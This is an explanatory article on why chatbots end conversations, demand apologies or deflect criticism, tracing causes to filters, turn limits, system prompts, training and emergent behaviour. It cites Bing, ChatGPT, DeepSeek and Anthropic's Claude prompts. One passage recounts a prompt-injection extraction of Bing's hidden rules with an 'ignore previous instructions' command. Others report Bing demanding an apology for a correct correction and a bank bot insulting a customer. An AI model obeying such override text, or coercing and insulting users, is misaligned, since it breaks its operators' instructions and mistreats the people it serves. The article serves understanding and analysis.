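# Why chatbots end conversations, demand apologies or deflect criticism, and how to tell scripted causes from emergent ones

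## What the behaviour is and which parts of a chatbot can produce it

A chatbot built on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, normally answers every message its user sends. Users have reported exceptions since early 2023, when Microsoft opened the chat mode of its Bing search engine to testers.

Some chatbots close the conversation. A reporter who clicked on a question about how Bing felt about being a search engine got the reply "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation", according to The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023). Some demand an apology or better manners. *Bing Unbound*, a round-up of user anecdotes, includes a chat that Bing threatened to end unless the user, who had corrected it about the date, apologised. Others deflect criticism with a stock phrase. For example, a chatbot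 might respond to a complaint about a wrong answer only by pointing to the feedback button. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) allows its chatbot Claude to mention the "thumbs down" button to a dissatisfied user, alongside a normal response.

Such conduct counts as unprompted when the user did not ask for it, even if someone else did. Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks Anthropic's instructions to Claude, quoted a line from November 2025 under which Claude "can insist on kindness and dignity" from a rude user. A user who faces that demand did not request it, but the vendor (the company that offers the chatbot to the public, whether or not it trained the model) had permitted it in writing. Anthropic went further on 12 November 2026, when its ban on sustained and needless cruelty toward its models took effect. Ending the conversation remains the company's main response, according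 to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*. The ban exempts ordinary frustration and pushback, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*.

It can be unclear who wrote even the user's side of an exchange. Bing had suggested the question that the reporter clicked on. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reproduces hidden instructions for Bing, one of which required the model to write suggestions for the user's next turn. If that instruction was in force, the model itself wrote the question at which the conversation stopped.

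### Ending, refusing and deflecting

When a chatbot ends a conversation, the user can no longer get an answer, either because the input box closes or because new messages get no reply. When it refuses, it declines one request and leaves the conversation open. When it deflects criticism, it also leaves the conversation open but doesn't decline a request, because criticism often doesn't contain one.

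Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, make a similar distinction between the first two. They call it a "bail" when a model exits a conversation by a method the experimenters have provided, and a refusal when it does not comply with what the user wants. Their refusals include steering the dialogue away from the user's goal, so they would count many deflections as refusals. They also found that models can exit without refusing. When they had three openly available models continue real conversations, this happened in between 0 and 13% of the conversations, depending on the model and the exit method. The figure is approximate for two of the three methods, because a model that exits may write nothing else to classify.

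Announcing the end of a conversation and ending it are separate events. A model can write "I would rather not continue" and then answer the next message, and a session can close without any announcement. In the Bing case, the reporter asked, "Did I say something wrong?" and got several blank responses, so something beyond the wording had changed, though the blank responses alone are not enough to identify what.

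### One message on its way through a chatbot

Suppose that a user, after several poor answers, types: "Wrong again. Are you even trying?"

Before the model processes that message, the vendor's software adds a system prompt to the start of the conversation. This prompt contains instructions for how the model should behave, which the user usually does not see, and it can directly change the reply. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4.7 to own its mistakes but added that it need not apologise to someone who is unnecessarily rude. Anthropic writes these prompts for its own website and mobile apps, and updates to them do not apply to its API, the connection through which other companies' programs reach the model. The same model can therefore answer the same complaint differently in two products.

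A prompt can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is dated 9 November, although the company had already listed Claude Opus 5 as an available model in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September. The published prompt may also be incomplete. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) got Fable 5.1 to describe rules for ending conversations that he could not find in its published prompt. According to its output, they came from a separate, unpublished block. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one has some support because Ensign and colleagues list similar rules that Anthropic supplied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

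The conversation history can also produce the behaviour. The software typically sends the model the earlier messages again with every new one, so the poor answers and any insults are part of the input for the next reply. Microsoft acknowledged that Bing's replies could take on the tone of the user's messages, but called this a scenario that needs a lot of prompting, as quoted in TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*. It also limited the length of a session, after which Bing started a new chat so that too much context would not confuse it, according to The Decoder (2023). The vendor can also add text to the history that the user never typed. Anthropic may send Claude reminders when a classifier fires, and in long conversations it appends one to the user's message.

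The model treats all this text as one sequence. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends its turn. McGregor compares this with improvised comedy, where an actor accepts the premise and builds on it. He told ChatGPT never to use the phrase "two bits", then typed "Shave and a haircut...", and ChatGPT replied with the forbidden words. The instruction was only one part of the text, and the familiar jingle had more influence on the reply. Products commonly draw at random from the likely tokens, rather than always selecting the most likely continuation as McGregor claims, so a second attempt may bring a different reply. Ensign and colleagues sampled ten outputs per prompt to reduce the effect of that variation.

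Safety tuning shifts these probabilities. After training the model on a large body of text, the company trains it further by rewarding preferred answers and discouraging harmful or embarrassing ones. This can make one phrase so probable that the model repeats it word for word. For example, when Ensign and colleagues gave GPT-4 artificial prompts representing situations in which some models leave the conversation, it answered "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" verbatim most of the time. Identical wording therefore doesn't prove that somebody stored a message in the product.

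A model can produce any wording or an empty reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes empty replies of two or three tokens, typically after a tool has returned a result. These can occur without any dispute with the user. To close a session, a model needs help from the surrounding software. One route is a tool call, a structured request that the model writes and the software carries out. Claude has a tool that closes the conversation. If the vendor has provided no such tool or equivalent signal, the session stays open even when the model says the chat is over.

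A classifier, a separate program that reads messages or answers, can block, replace or cut off a reply. On Anthropic's API, classifiers can interrupt an answer after its first few words. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that refusals will continue unless they remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the history. To the user, this can look as if the chatbot has taken offence.

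The interface controls what appears on the screen. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* told developers that the classifier's signal came without a refusal message and that they had to provide their own. An app developer who never worked on the model may therefore have written a first-person apology that appears in a shopping app. An interface can also count messages, start a new session or disable the input box.

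For developers, Anthropic's API records why each reply stopped. Few of the reasons have anything to do with the subject of the conversation.

| Recorded reason | What happened |
|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model finished its reply |
| `max_tokens` | The reply reached the length limit in the developer's request |
| `stop_sequence` | The model wrote a string that the developer had listed as a stop signal |
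| `tool_use` | The model requested a tool that the developer's program must run |
| `pause_turn` | A series of tool calls on Anthropic's servers reached its limit, by default ten rounds |
| `refusal` | A safety classifier intervened |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The conversation and the reply filled the space the model can process |

The label `refusal` means that a classifier intervened. When the model itself declines, its refusal appears as ordinary text, without this label. Requests that fail an input check are stopped earlier and return an error code.

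### Four causes of the same words

Now let the answer to the complaint be: "I would rather not continue."

A message that ends the conversation, demands an apology or deflects criticism may be fixed text that a developer wrote in advance. The interface shows it in place of the model's own text, or after it, when, for example, a classifier flags the conversation or the user reaches a message limit. It can appear even if the model was halfway through a civil answer.

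The behaviour may be instructed, meaning that it follows a written instruction given to the model. Ensign and colleagues quote a rule for Bing that required the model to stop responding and end the conversation when it was in a confrontation with the user. The model composes the sentence, so the wording can vary from chat to chat, but the vendor decided in advance that it should withdraw. The model sometimes repeats words from its instructions. When the journalist Kevin Roose asked Bing to show him its rules, it called them "confidential and permanent", the same words as in the hidden instruction that McGregor reproduces.

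Trained behaviour persists without an instruction in the system prompt, because training rewarded it or something close to it. Perhaps the people who rated practice answers preferred those that withdrew from hostile exchanges, and the model now withdraws from mildly irritated ones too. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests, the model handled them better on claude.ai, where its system prompt contained safety instructions, than on the API without a system prompt. The difference is a rough measure of what the instructions added.

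Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody wrote as text, gave as an instruction or set as a training target. In the first stage of training, a model learns from a lot of human writing, including quarrels, so when a transcript reads like a quarrel, "I would rather not continue" is a plausible next line.

The border between trained and emergent conduct is the hardest to draw. Ensign and colleagues write that training does not intentionally or directly select for a preference to leave conversations. Such a preference could still be a by-product of training to refuse, which would make it trained conduct under the words "something close to it". An outsider who does not know what the company rewarded often cannot tell which it is. McGregor claims that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech can explain every response in Roose's conversation from the rules exchange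 onward. That may be true, but an explanation this broad would fit almost any transcript, and it does not identify which of the three caused a given reply.

The same behaviour can also have different causes in different versions of a chatbot. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes short corrective instructions that Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 and dropped for Claude 4.0. Claude 4.0 still correctly counted the letter R in "strawberry", one of the problems the instructions had addressed, and O'Reilly infers that training had replaced them. The inference is reasonable, though it comes from outside Anthropic.

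### Why the cause matters

The cause determines who can fix the behaviour. An app developer can rewrite a fixed message, and a vendor can edit its system prompt without changing the model. Trained behaviour needs new training by the company that made the model, although an added instruction may help in the meantime. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes such a stopgap. The model's answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and the company largely fixed the problem by changing the claude.ai system prompt, leaving the work on training for future releases. Emergent behaviour may not come from any particular text that can be deleted, so a vendor may have to shorten sessions, as Microsoft did, or train the model not to behave that way.

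Gândul's *Chatbot-ul unei bănci din România a jignit un client* reports that a customer of Libra Internet Bank in Romania told its assistant, Lia, that he was wasting his time. Lia replied that it wanted him to talk to a human, called him an idiot and announced a transfer to a colleague. The bank apologised, explained that AI systems can in rare cases reproduce language patterns from their interactions with users, and added safeguards. As the vendor, it took responsibility for the insult, but its explanation leaves the cause unclear. The model may have learned the word from earlier customers' chats or echoed the current conversation, and those faults need different fixes.

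The cause also determines whether an episode reveals anything about the model. A stored sentence reveals nothing, and an instructed exit shows mainly that the model follows instructions. Ensign and colleagues study exits partly because they might reveal preferences that nobody meant to train, which would bear on whether AI systems have interests. They treat Bing's endings as separate from that question. "I prefer not to continue" is worded as a preference, but they attribute Bing's endings to a classifier or to written instructions, neither of which Microsoft had intended for the model's welfare.

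## Fixed messages, filters and session limits outside the model

The first thing to check when a chatbot behaves strangely is whether the model wrote the message. If a developer stored the message in the product, we can explain it without a theory about the model's training or preferences. Users can also collect much of the evidence from the screen, without access to the system.

### How a filter stops an answer

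The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The vendor's software checks each message or answer against the list and stops the exchange if it finds a match, however harmless the context. A classifier is more flexible because it sorts text into categories such as hate speech or self-harm, so it can flag a sentence that contains no forbidden word.

Either kind of filter can check the user's message, the model's answer or both. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), an account of its safeguards, describes classifiers for prompts and for generated responses. When a filter flags text, the software may withhold the generated answer, divert the user to a different topic or send them to ordinary web search.

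If the user's message triggers the filter, the software can show a stored message before the model has written anything. If the model's answer triggers it, the user may already have read part of the answer, because chatbots usually display text as the model writes it. The software then replaces the visible text with a stored message.

404 Media, a technology news site, described a harmless example from Copilot, Microsoft's later name for Bing's chatbot. A user asked what the slang word "gyatt" means. Copilot began a correct definition, which mentioned buttocks, then stopped mid-sentence, deleted everything and displayed "Hmm…let's try a different topic. Sorry about that." A classifier for sexual content may have reacted to the definition, but the message didn't include a reason.

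The software can also lock the session by marking the conversation as closed, then disabling the input box or not responding to new messages. One practical reason to do this is that flagged text left in the history could set off the filter again on the next turn.

### The Bloomberg test of Bing

The Bing conversation that stopped at a question about feelings took place in February 2023. The Bloomberg reporter, whose article The Star carried, thanked Bing for being cheerful and told it she was glad to talk to a search engine so eager to help. Bing replied that she was very welcome and offered follow-up questions. She clicked on "How do you feel about being a search engine?" and got the message that Bing preferred not to continue, followed by "I'm still learning so I appreciate your understanding and patience." When she then asked whether she had said something wrong, she got the blank responses.

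The best evidence for a filter is the identical wording. Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023) carries an Associated Press report from 22 February in which Bing gave the same two sentences, word for word, in reply to technical questions about how it works and about its rules. A model composing separate answers about feelings and technical matters would normally vary the text.

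The rest of the conversation is also consistent with a cause outside the model. It contained no quarrel for the model to continue, and Bing's written rule about withdrawing from confrontations doesn't apply to a user who has only said thank you. The blank replies match Microsoft's description of software that withholds generated text. The Associated Press also noted that Bing was declining questions it would have answered a week earlier. Microsoft could have retrained the model in that time, but a filter or a new instruction is quicker to add.

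Bing seems to have had some check on its output that month. According to B&T's *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot*, an Associated Press reporter saw Bing produce a hostile answer, quickly delete it and try to change the subject.

The suggested question is weaker evidence. Microsoft's April account describes such suggestions as "pre-written", and one of its examples, "Why won't Bing respond on some topics?", looks like stored text. But "pre-written" could mean only that the text was ready before the user clicked. The model may then have written it, as the hidden instructions that McGregor reproduces imply. Either way, Bing suggested a question that it then would not answer. Separate programs handling the suggestion and the ending would easily explain this, but a language model can also contradict itself within two turns.

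Other parts of the episode don't help to identify a filter. Either a developer or the model could have written "I prefer", and an instruction could have told the model to recite exactly those two sentences. A model can also return an empty reply without any filter. Microsoft's spokesperson said that the company had updated the service several times and would "continue to tune our techniques and limits", but didn't specify the changes.

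Microsoft later treated these endings as a fault. In late April 2023, its *Bing Preview Release Notes* included an item headed "Reducing End-of-conversation Triggers", which quoted the same stock sentence and another, "It might be time to move on to a new topic", as examples of unnecessary endings. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote that week that an update had cut the "most egregious category" of endings without obvious reason by more than three times, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023). The references to triggers and to a category that could be counted are consistent with a classifier, but neither statement names the mechanism. A filter with a stored message is still the most likely cause of what the reporter saw, and the main alternative is that the model was instructed to use that wording.

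Bing's response to her second test may have had a different cause. When she asked whether she could call the chatbot Sydney as a pretend name, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I have nothing to tell you about Sydney", and added, "This conversation is over. Goodbye." Unlike the stock message, this reply addresses her request, so the model may have composed it under a written instruction to keep the name secret. Bing had told an early user that Sydney was an internal alias "not disclosed to the public", according to Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You*.

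A simple word filter on "Sydney" would not easily explain another exchange that Gizmodo reported. A Reddit user wrote, "Please give us a sign that you're still there, Sydney", and Bing used the name in its reply, which offered a blog post on that theme. Microsoft may have changed the filter between the two chats, or a developer may have stored a special message for direct questions about the name. The article describes no further message from the reporter after "Goodbye", so it is also unclear whether the software locked the session.

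### Bing's turn limits

Bing could also stop a conversation because it had become too long. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question from the user plus Bing's reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the history.

Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, the post announcing the first increase in the limits, confirms that the original limits began on Friday, 17 February 2023. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the new limits from that post, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* dates the post to the following Tuesday.

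Microsoft's managers announced most of the later increases on Twitter. Digital Trends (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* quote Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) quotes Jordi Ribas, who was responsible for search and AI. Users were the first to report two of the increases. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* relied on online reports, while Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) cited confirmation from another vice president.

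| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Windows Central |
| 24 February | no change reported | 100 | Digital Trends |
| Early March | 8 | no change reported | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 | Windows Central |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 | Tech Newsday |
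| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |

In February 2024 Microsoft still described a limit on turns per session in its account of Copilot in Bing, without giving the number.

Whether the limit explains a stopped chat in an old screenshot depends on the date. A chat that stopped after five turns on 18 February had reached the limit, but the same stop in June needs another explanation. The limit is also a poor explanation for the Bloomberg test, which ended on the second turn of the reported exchange, a day after Microsoft had raised the limit to six.

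Users at first had no easy way to see how close they were to the turn limit. Microsoft then added a turn counter and coloured stoplights below each reply, according to another edition of its *Bing Preview Release Notes*. The same notes mention changes to chat behaviours that had made responses "appear defensive or adversarial". The counter was useful because one of the stock endings, the suggestion to move on to a new topic, sounds very much like the prompt at the turn limit.

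### ChatGPT and the forbidden names

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the site's own tests produced the same failure with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and an error notice, and ended the chat. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Crashes If You Mention the Name "David Mayer"* reports that users had to open a new window to continue.

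This failure looks much more like a word filter than the Bing endings do. The name caused an error anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation about something else. The New York Times cites the two professors' work in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. 404 Media also tried the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit, and none of them caused an error, so the failure depended on particular names and not on a general difficulty with discussing real people.

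One test suggests that the filter checked ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT also failed when a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A simple comparison of the user's message with a list of forbidden names would have missed the reversed name, but a check on the answer would have caught it as soon as the model wrote it the right way round.

The reason for the list is unclear. Turley had written that ChatGPT falsely reported a sexual harassment claim against him, which would give OpenAI a motive to block his name. 404 Media found no obvious reason for blocking Zittrain's name. Users speculated that "David Mayer" was blocked because of a request under European data protection law.

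OpenAI later removed the block on "David Mayer". According to The Independent, several other names still stopped ChatGPT in December 2024, including Turley, Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI could since have removed those blocks as quietly as it imposed them, so the names may no longer stop ChatGPT in late 2026. A user can check by typing one of them into a new chat.

### DeepSeek's disappearing answers

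The Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot in January 2025 that would begin to answer a political question and then delete its answer. When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it started to describe the 1989 massacre, then replaced the text with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Fortune (2025) found this on both the website and the app.

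The news agency AFP had the same experience when it asked about the mass detention of Uighurs in Xinjiang. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the app accurately listed many of human rights groups' claims, but the answer vanished after a couple of seconds. The German broadcaster DW saw an answer about Taiwan's status disappear in a similar way.

These cases show that the model could produce the answer, but a later step stopped the user from keeping it. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, a paper from August 2026, attributes this to filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor prompts and completions and can overwrite a response.

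NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* found that the chatbot might delete its answer to a question one time and answer the same question immediately another time. This may be because the model writes a somewhat different answer each time, so a filter on the output has different text to check.

DeepSeek's models also avoid political subjects even when no text is deleted. When DW asked four further questions about Taiwan in Chinese, the chatbot ignored three and answered the fourth with official slogans. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes before an answer with the answer itself, for the 99 topics with the most censored articles in the audit's dataset. For nearly all of these topics, the reasoning contained more keywords from the question than the answer did. A keyword count is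 a rough measure, because the reasoning may simply be longer, but the result suggests that some of the suppression happens while the model is writing.

DeepSeek was still replacing answers in August 2025. MRC Free Speech America's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025), published on 14 August, includes a screen recording of DeepSeek writing a long answer about a protest ten days earlier and then replacing it with the same stock line. The publisher is an advocacy group, but the recording matches what several news organisations had seen in January. A year later, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the filters in the present tense, so they are probably still in use, though a description is weaker evidence than a new recording.

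### Signs of a fixed message, and how they mislead

Identical wording is usually the first sign of a fixed message that a user notices. It is most informative when it appears in different contexts, as when Bing gave the same reply to questions about feelings and about technical matters. But safety tuning can also make a model repeat itself word for word, as GPT-4 did with its stock refusal in experiments by Ensign and colleagues. *R1dacted* (2025) found a looser form of repetition in DeepSeek-V3, a model that contributed to R1's training. Given 10,030 prompts that tend to set off censorship in R1, V3 responded to 1,296 (12.92%) with template-like text that was positive about China and did not properly answer the question. It directly refused only 48.

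Varied wording doesn't rule out a filter either, because a vendor can store more than one message. Bing had at least two stock endings. Futurism reports that Reddit users who tested DeepSeek found a second message besides the one about scope, an invitation to "chat about math, coding, and logic problems instead".

Text that appears and then vanishes is stronger evidence of a filter outside the model. A model only adds tokens, so other software must erase words from the user's screen. The deletion doesn't show whether the replacement text is a stored message or a new answer generated by the model. A connection failure can also remove a half-finished reply, so repeated disappearances on the same subject are more convincing than a single one. The user will see no deletion if the filter stops their message before the model starts, or if the product holds back each answer until the check is complete.

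A disabled input box proves that the software closed the session, but not what triggered the closure. A word filter closed the ChatGPT conversations, and a turn limit could stop a Bing chat, but the Claude model itself decides when to use its tool for closing conversations. The input box can also stay open after a chatbot has stopped giving real answers. After Bing's stock ending, the Bloomberg reporter could still send a message but got only blank replies.

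The last sign is that the behaviour disappears when the same model runs elsewhere. People can test this with DeepSeek's R1 because the company has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without DeepSeek's app. NBC News observed that the censorship appeared to occur when people used DeepSeek's own app or website. If an answer that is removed in the app stays visible on another service, a filter in the app is a likely cause. But the other service may also use a different system prompt, model version or settings, and any of these could remove the behaviour.

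*R1dacted* examines censorship that is in R1 itself and therefore remains when people run the model locally. If R1 gives an evasive answer on a private computer, DeepSeek's filter didn't cause that answer, but the app may still filter other answers. When a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders can't properly compare the app with the model alone. They can sometimes reach the model through an API, but the company may apply filters there too.

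## Instructions in the system prompt

If no filter or turn limit explains an episode, the vendor may have told the model to behave that way. System prompts often cover situations that most users never create, such as a stream of insults. The user sees the chatbot suddenly withdraw or ask for better manners, but does not see the instruction.

### Why instructed behaviour can look spontaneous

Instructions about manners are usually conditional. On Anthropic's website and apps, Claude receives instructions about rude users at the start of every conversation, but they have little visible effect until a user is rude. Someone who has chatted politely for months may lose their temper once and get a kind of reply they have never seen before.

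Vendors can also tell a model to keep quiet about its instructions. In 2024 Anthropic told Claude never to mention the information in its prompt unless it was pertinent to the user's question. In one prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic also told the model not to explain its refusals, because doing so comes across as "preachy and annoying". A user who got a one-line refusal from that model might have thought it was offended, when Anthropic had asked for short refusals without reasons. The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 could have a similar effect, because it says shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off".

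Two users who trigger the same instruction will rarely get identical replies, because the instruction sets only the policy and the model writes the wording.

The system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a worked example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises the video game character Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. In September 2026, Willison typed the parent's exact request into Claude and got the same refusal and the same axolotl, almost word for word, except that the axolotl was "blazing" across the letters instead of "grinding". Someone who hadn't read the prompt would have credited the model with the idea. The match was closer than usual because the request came straight from the example. An instruction without a sample answer leaves much more of the wording to the model.

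The behaviour can also vary under a single instruction. If the prompt says that Claude "can" do something, Claude may do it for one user and not for the next. Many instructions also require the model to judge something, such as whether somebody is "unnecessarily" rude, and it may judge two similar messages differently.

### Bing's rule about confrontations

Bing's rule, which Ensign and colleagues quote, was stricter: the model had to end the conversation whenever it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Almost any complaint involves some tension, so a model that applied the rule literally could end the conversation with a user who had only pointed out a mistake.

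The rule doesn't cover apologies. In the anecdote from *Bing Unbound*, Bing threatened to end the chat unless the user apologised for correcting it about the date. The rule could explain the threat, if it was in force at the time. But a model that followed the rule strictly would have ended the chat, so the offer to continue in return for an apology must have come from somewhere else.

Users discovered Bing's hidden instructions by getting the chatbot to print them. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, told Bing to ignore its previous instructions and write out the text at the start of the conversation, a technique called prompt injection. Bing responded with a long list of rules for a chatbot internally named Sydney.

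A printout like this could be an invention, since a model can write a plausible set of rules. But another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same list by a different method, and a model would be unlikely to invent the same rules twice. Microsoft then confirmed to the technology news site The Verge that the rules were genuine and part of a list of controls that it was still adjusting. Bing also called its rules "confidential and permanent" when Kevin Roose asked for them, but this is weaker evidence because the list was already circulating online and Bing could search the web.

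Bing clearly had hidden rules, but it is less clear when they included the confrontation rule. Microsoft confirmed the list that was circulating in mid-February and said that the list was changing. In Roose's conversation on 14 February, which lasted about two hours, Bing repeatedly declared its love for him while he objected and tried to change the subject, and it never ended the chat. Either the rule was not yet in the prompt or the model failed to follow it.

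Microsoft may have added the rule in response to episodes like this one. If so, the earliest threats to end a chat came before the rule and need a different explanation. Anyone attributing the behavior in an old Bing screenshot to the rule should look for a copy of the prompt from the same few days.

### What Anthropic told Claude about rude users

Changes to Claude's instructions are easier to track because Anthropic publishes dated versions and keeps the old ones online. The earliest are from 12 July 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was supposed to tell unhappy users that it couldn't learn from the current conversation, but that they could press the thumbs-down button to send feedback to Anthropic. The much shorter prompts for Claude Opus 3 and Claude Haiku 3 from the same day don't mention unhappy users.

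The July instruction didn't tell Claude to address the complaint itself, so a reply that only pointed to the button would have complied. A user who got such a reply may have been seeing a deflection that Anthropic had scripted. By October 2024, the prompt for Haiku 3.5 told Claude to respond normally and then mention the button, and it covered rude users as well as dissatisfied ones. Anthropic used nearly the same instruction in the first prompts for Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and Haiku 4.5, from October 2025.

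On 19 November 2025 Anthropic changed the text for both of these models, and on 24 November it published a prompt for Opus 4.5 with the same wording. Mentioning the button became optional. Anthropic also added a separate instruction for rude users, whom it had previously handled like any other dissatisfied user. Under this instruction, Claude need not apologise to someone who is "unnecessarily rude, mean, or insulting" and can insist on kindness and dignity, on the grounds that it deserves respectful engagement.

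For Opus 4.5, this permission lasted less than two months. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) contains both versions of the prompt, and the one dated 18 January 2026 omits the line about insisting on kindness. Under the new wording, Claude should own its mistakes and fix them without "excessive apology". Claude still need not apologise to someone who is unnecessarily rude, and it should not become increasingly submissive towards an abusive user. But the goal is now to "stay focused on solving the problem", and the text doesn't suggest asking the user for anything. Anthropic used the same passage for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February and for Opus 4.7 in April.

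Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a different instruction. As Willison quotes it, Claude was to remain polite if a person became "abusive or unkind", and could use its conversation-ending tool if it was being mistreated, after one warning. Of these prompts, this one is the closest to Bing's rule, which required neither a warning nor mistreatment.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), dated 1 September, returns to a shortened version of the January text. It includes neither the line about insisting on kindness nor the conversation-ending tool.

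The line stayed longer in the smaller models' prompts. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also received new prompts on 18 January 2026, and both prompts kept it. When Willison looked at the archive in September, the January prompt was still the latest one for Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic continued to list among its most recent models. Someone whom Claude told to be kind in the summer of 2026 would therefore need to check which model they were using, because the published prompt explicitly allowed this for Haiku 4.5 but not for Opus 4.7.

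### One insult under five instructions

Suppose a user has already insulted Claude several times and now writes, "Wrong year again, you useless machine." The replies in this table are invented examples of what each instruction encourages.

| Prompt | Instruction | Illustrative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, July 2024 | Point an unhappy user to the feedback button | "I can't learn from this conversation, but you can press the thumbs-down button to send feedback to Anthropic." |
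| Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Respond normally and mention the button | "Sorry about that. The treaty was signed in 1648. You can use the thumbs-down button to send feedback." |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | No need to apologise; may insist on kindness | "It was 1648. I'm happy to keep helping, but please speak to me with respect." |
| Opus 4.5, January 2026, and Fable 5.1 | Own the mistake, don't grovel, solve the problem | "I got the year wrong again. It was 1648, and I'll check the other dates too." |
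| Fable 5, June 2026 | Stay polite; may end the chat after one warning | "It was 1648. If the insults continue, I may end this conversation." |

The November instruction made insisting on kindness optional, so it would also permit the plain correction from January. A single reply therefore often fits more than one version of the prompt.

In these passages, Anthropic excuses Claude from apologising but does not tell it to demand an apology. If Claude says that it will not continue until the user apologises, the November line is the closest to an instruction to do so, since a model could treat an apology as a form of kindness. But Claude would be going beyond what Anthropic wrote, and training or the conversation would have to explain why.

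### What other companies publish

It was unusual when Anthropic began publishing its system prompts. Alex Albert, who handled developer relations for the company, announced the plan on X. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* noted that companies usually guard such information closely.

xAI published the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok had been bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The case shows how a hidden instruction can produce behaviour that no user asked for, although the evidence for the cause is xAI's own account. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It helps readers judge what the company intended, but it isn't the text that ChatGPT receives at the start of a chat.

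For many other chatbots, outsiders have to rely on copies of the system prompt that users extract, as they did with Bing. Anthropic published the sentence that permitted Claude to insist on kindness, but a competitor may have given its model the same permission without telling anyone. The lack of a known instruction therefore isn't good evidence that a chatbot acted without one.

### Finding the prompt that applied

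Even Anthropic's archive may not contain the prompt used in a particular conversation. For each current model, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which applies to certain chats without web search. It doesn't publish the versions used in all other chats. Those versions could have identical wording about rude users, but outsiders can't check.

Rules missing from a published system prompt may still apply. Fable 5's published prompt let Claude end abusive conversations after a single warning. Fable 5.1's omits the rules for the conversation-ending tool, which could suggest that Anthropic had removed the ability. But the unpublished rules that Willison got Fable 5.1 to describe still allow it to end abusive conversations after several attempts at redirection and a clear warning. That account is consistent with Anthropic's description of the feature as a last resort after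 multiple attempts at redirection. Anthropic had probably moved the rules to a different part of the prompt and made them more cautious.

The dates in the archive are not completely reliable either. An entry for Haiku 3.5 dated 22 October 2024 includes a prompt that mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose identifier contains a date in February 2025. Anthropic must have changed the text later without changing the date. Independent copies can help check the dates. Willison (2025) quoted the line about kindness and dignity on the date Anthropic gives for the Opus 4.5 prompt, so that line was not a later addition.

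The user may also be wrong about which model answered. According to Anthropic's November 2026 prompt for Opus 5, a safety mechanism can redirect a question from Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 to Opus 5. The prompt includes a company estimate that this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Users can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. The new model then receives the earlier replies, which were written under another model's instructions, and may continue in the same tone.

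### From the instruction to the reply

Finding the right prompt shows what the vendor asked for, but not whether the instruction caused the reply. If Sonnet 4.5 asked a rude user for respect in December 2025, the prompt is an obvious possible cause, but the model might have written the same sentence without it. The direct test is to run the same conversation with and without the instruction.

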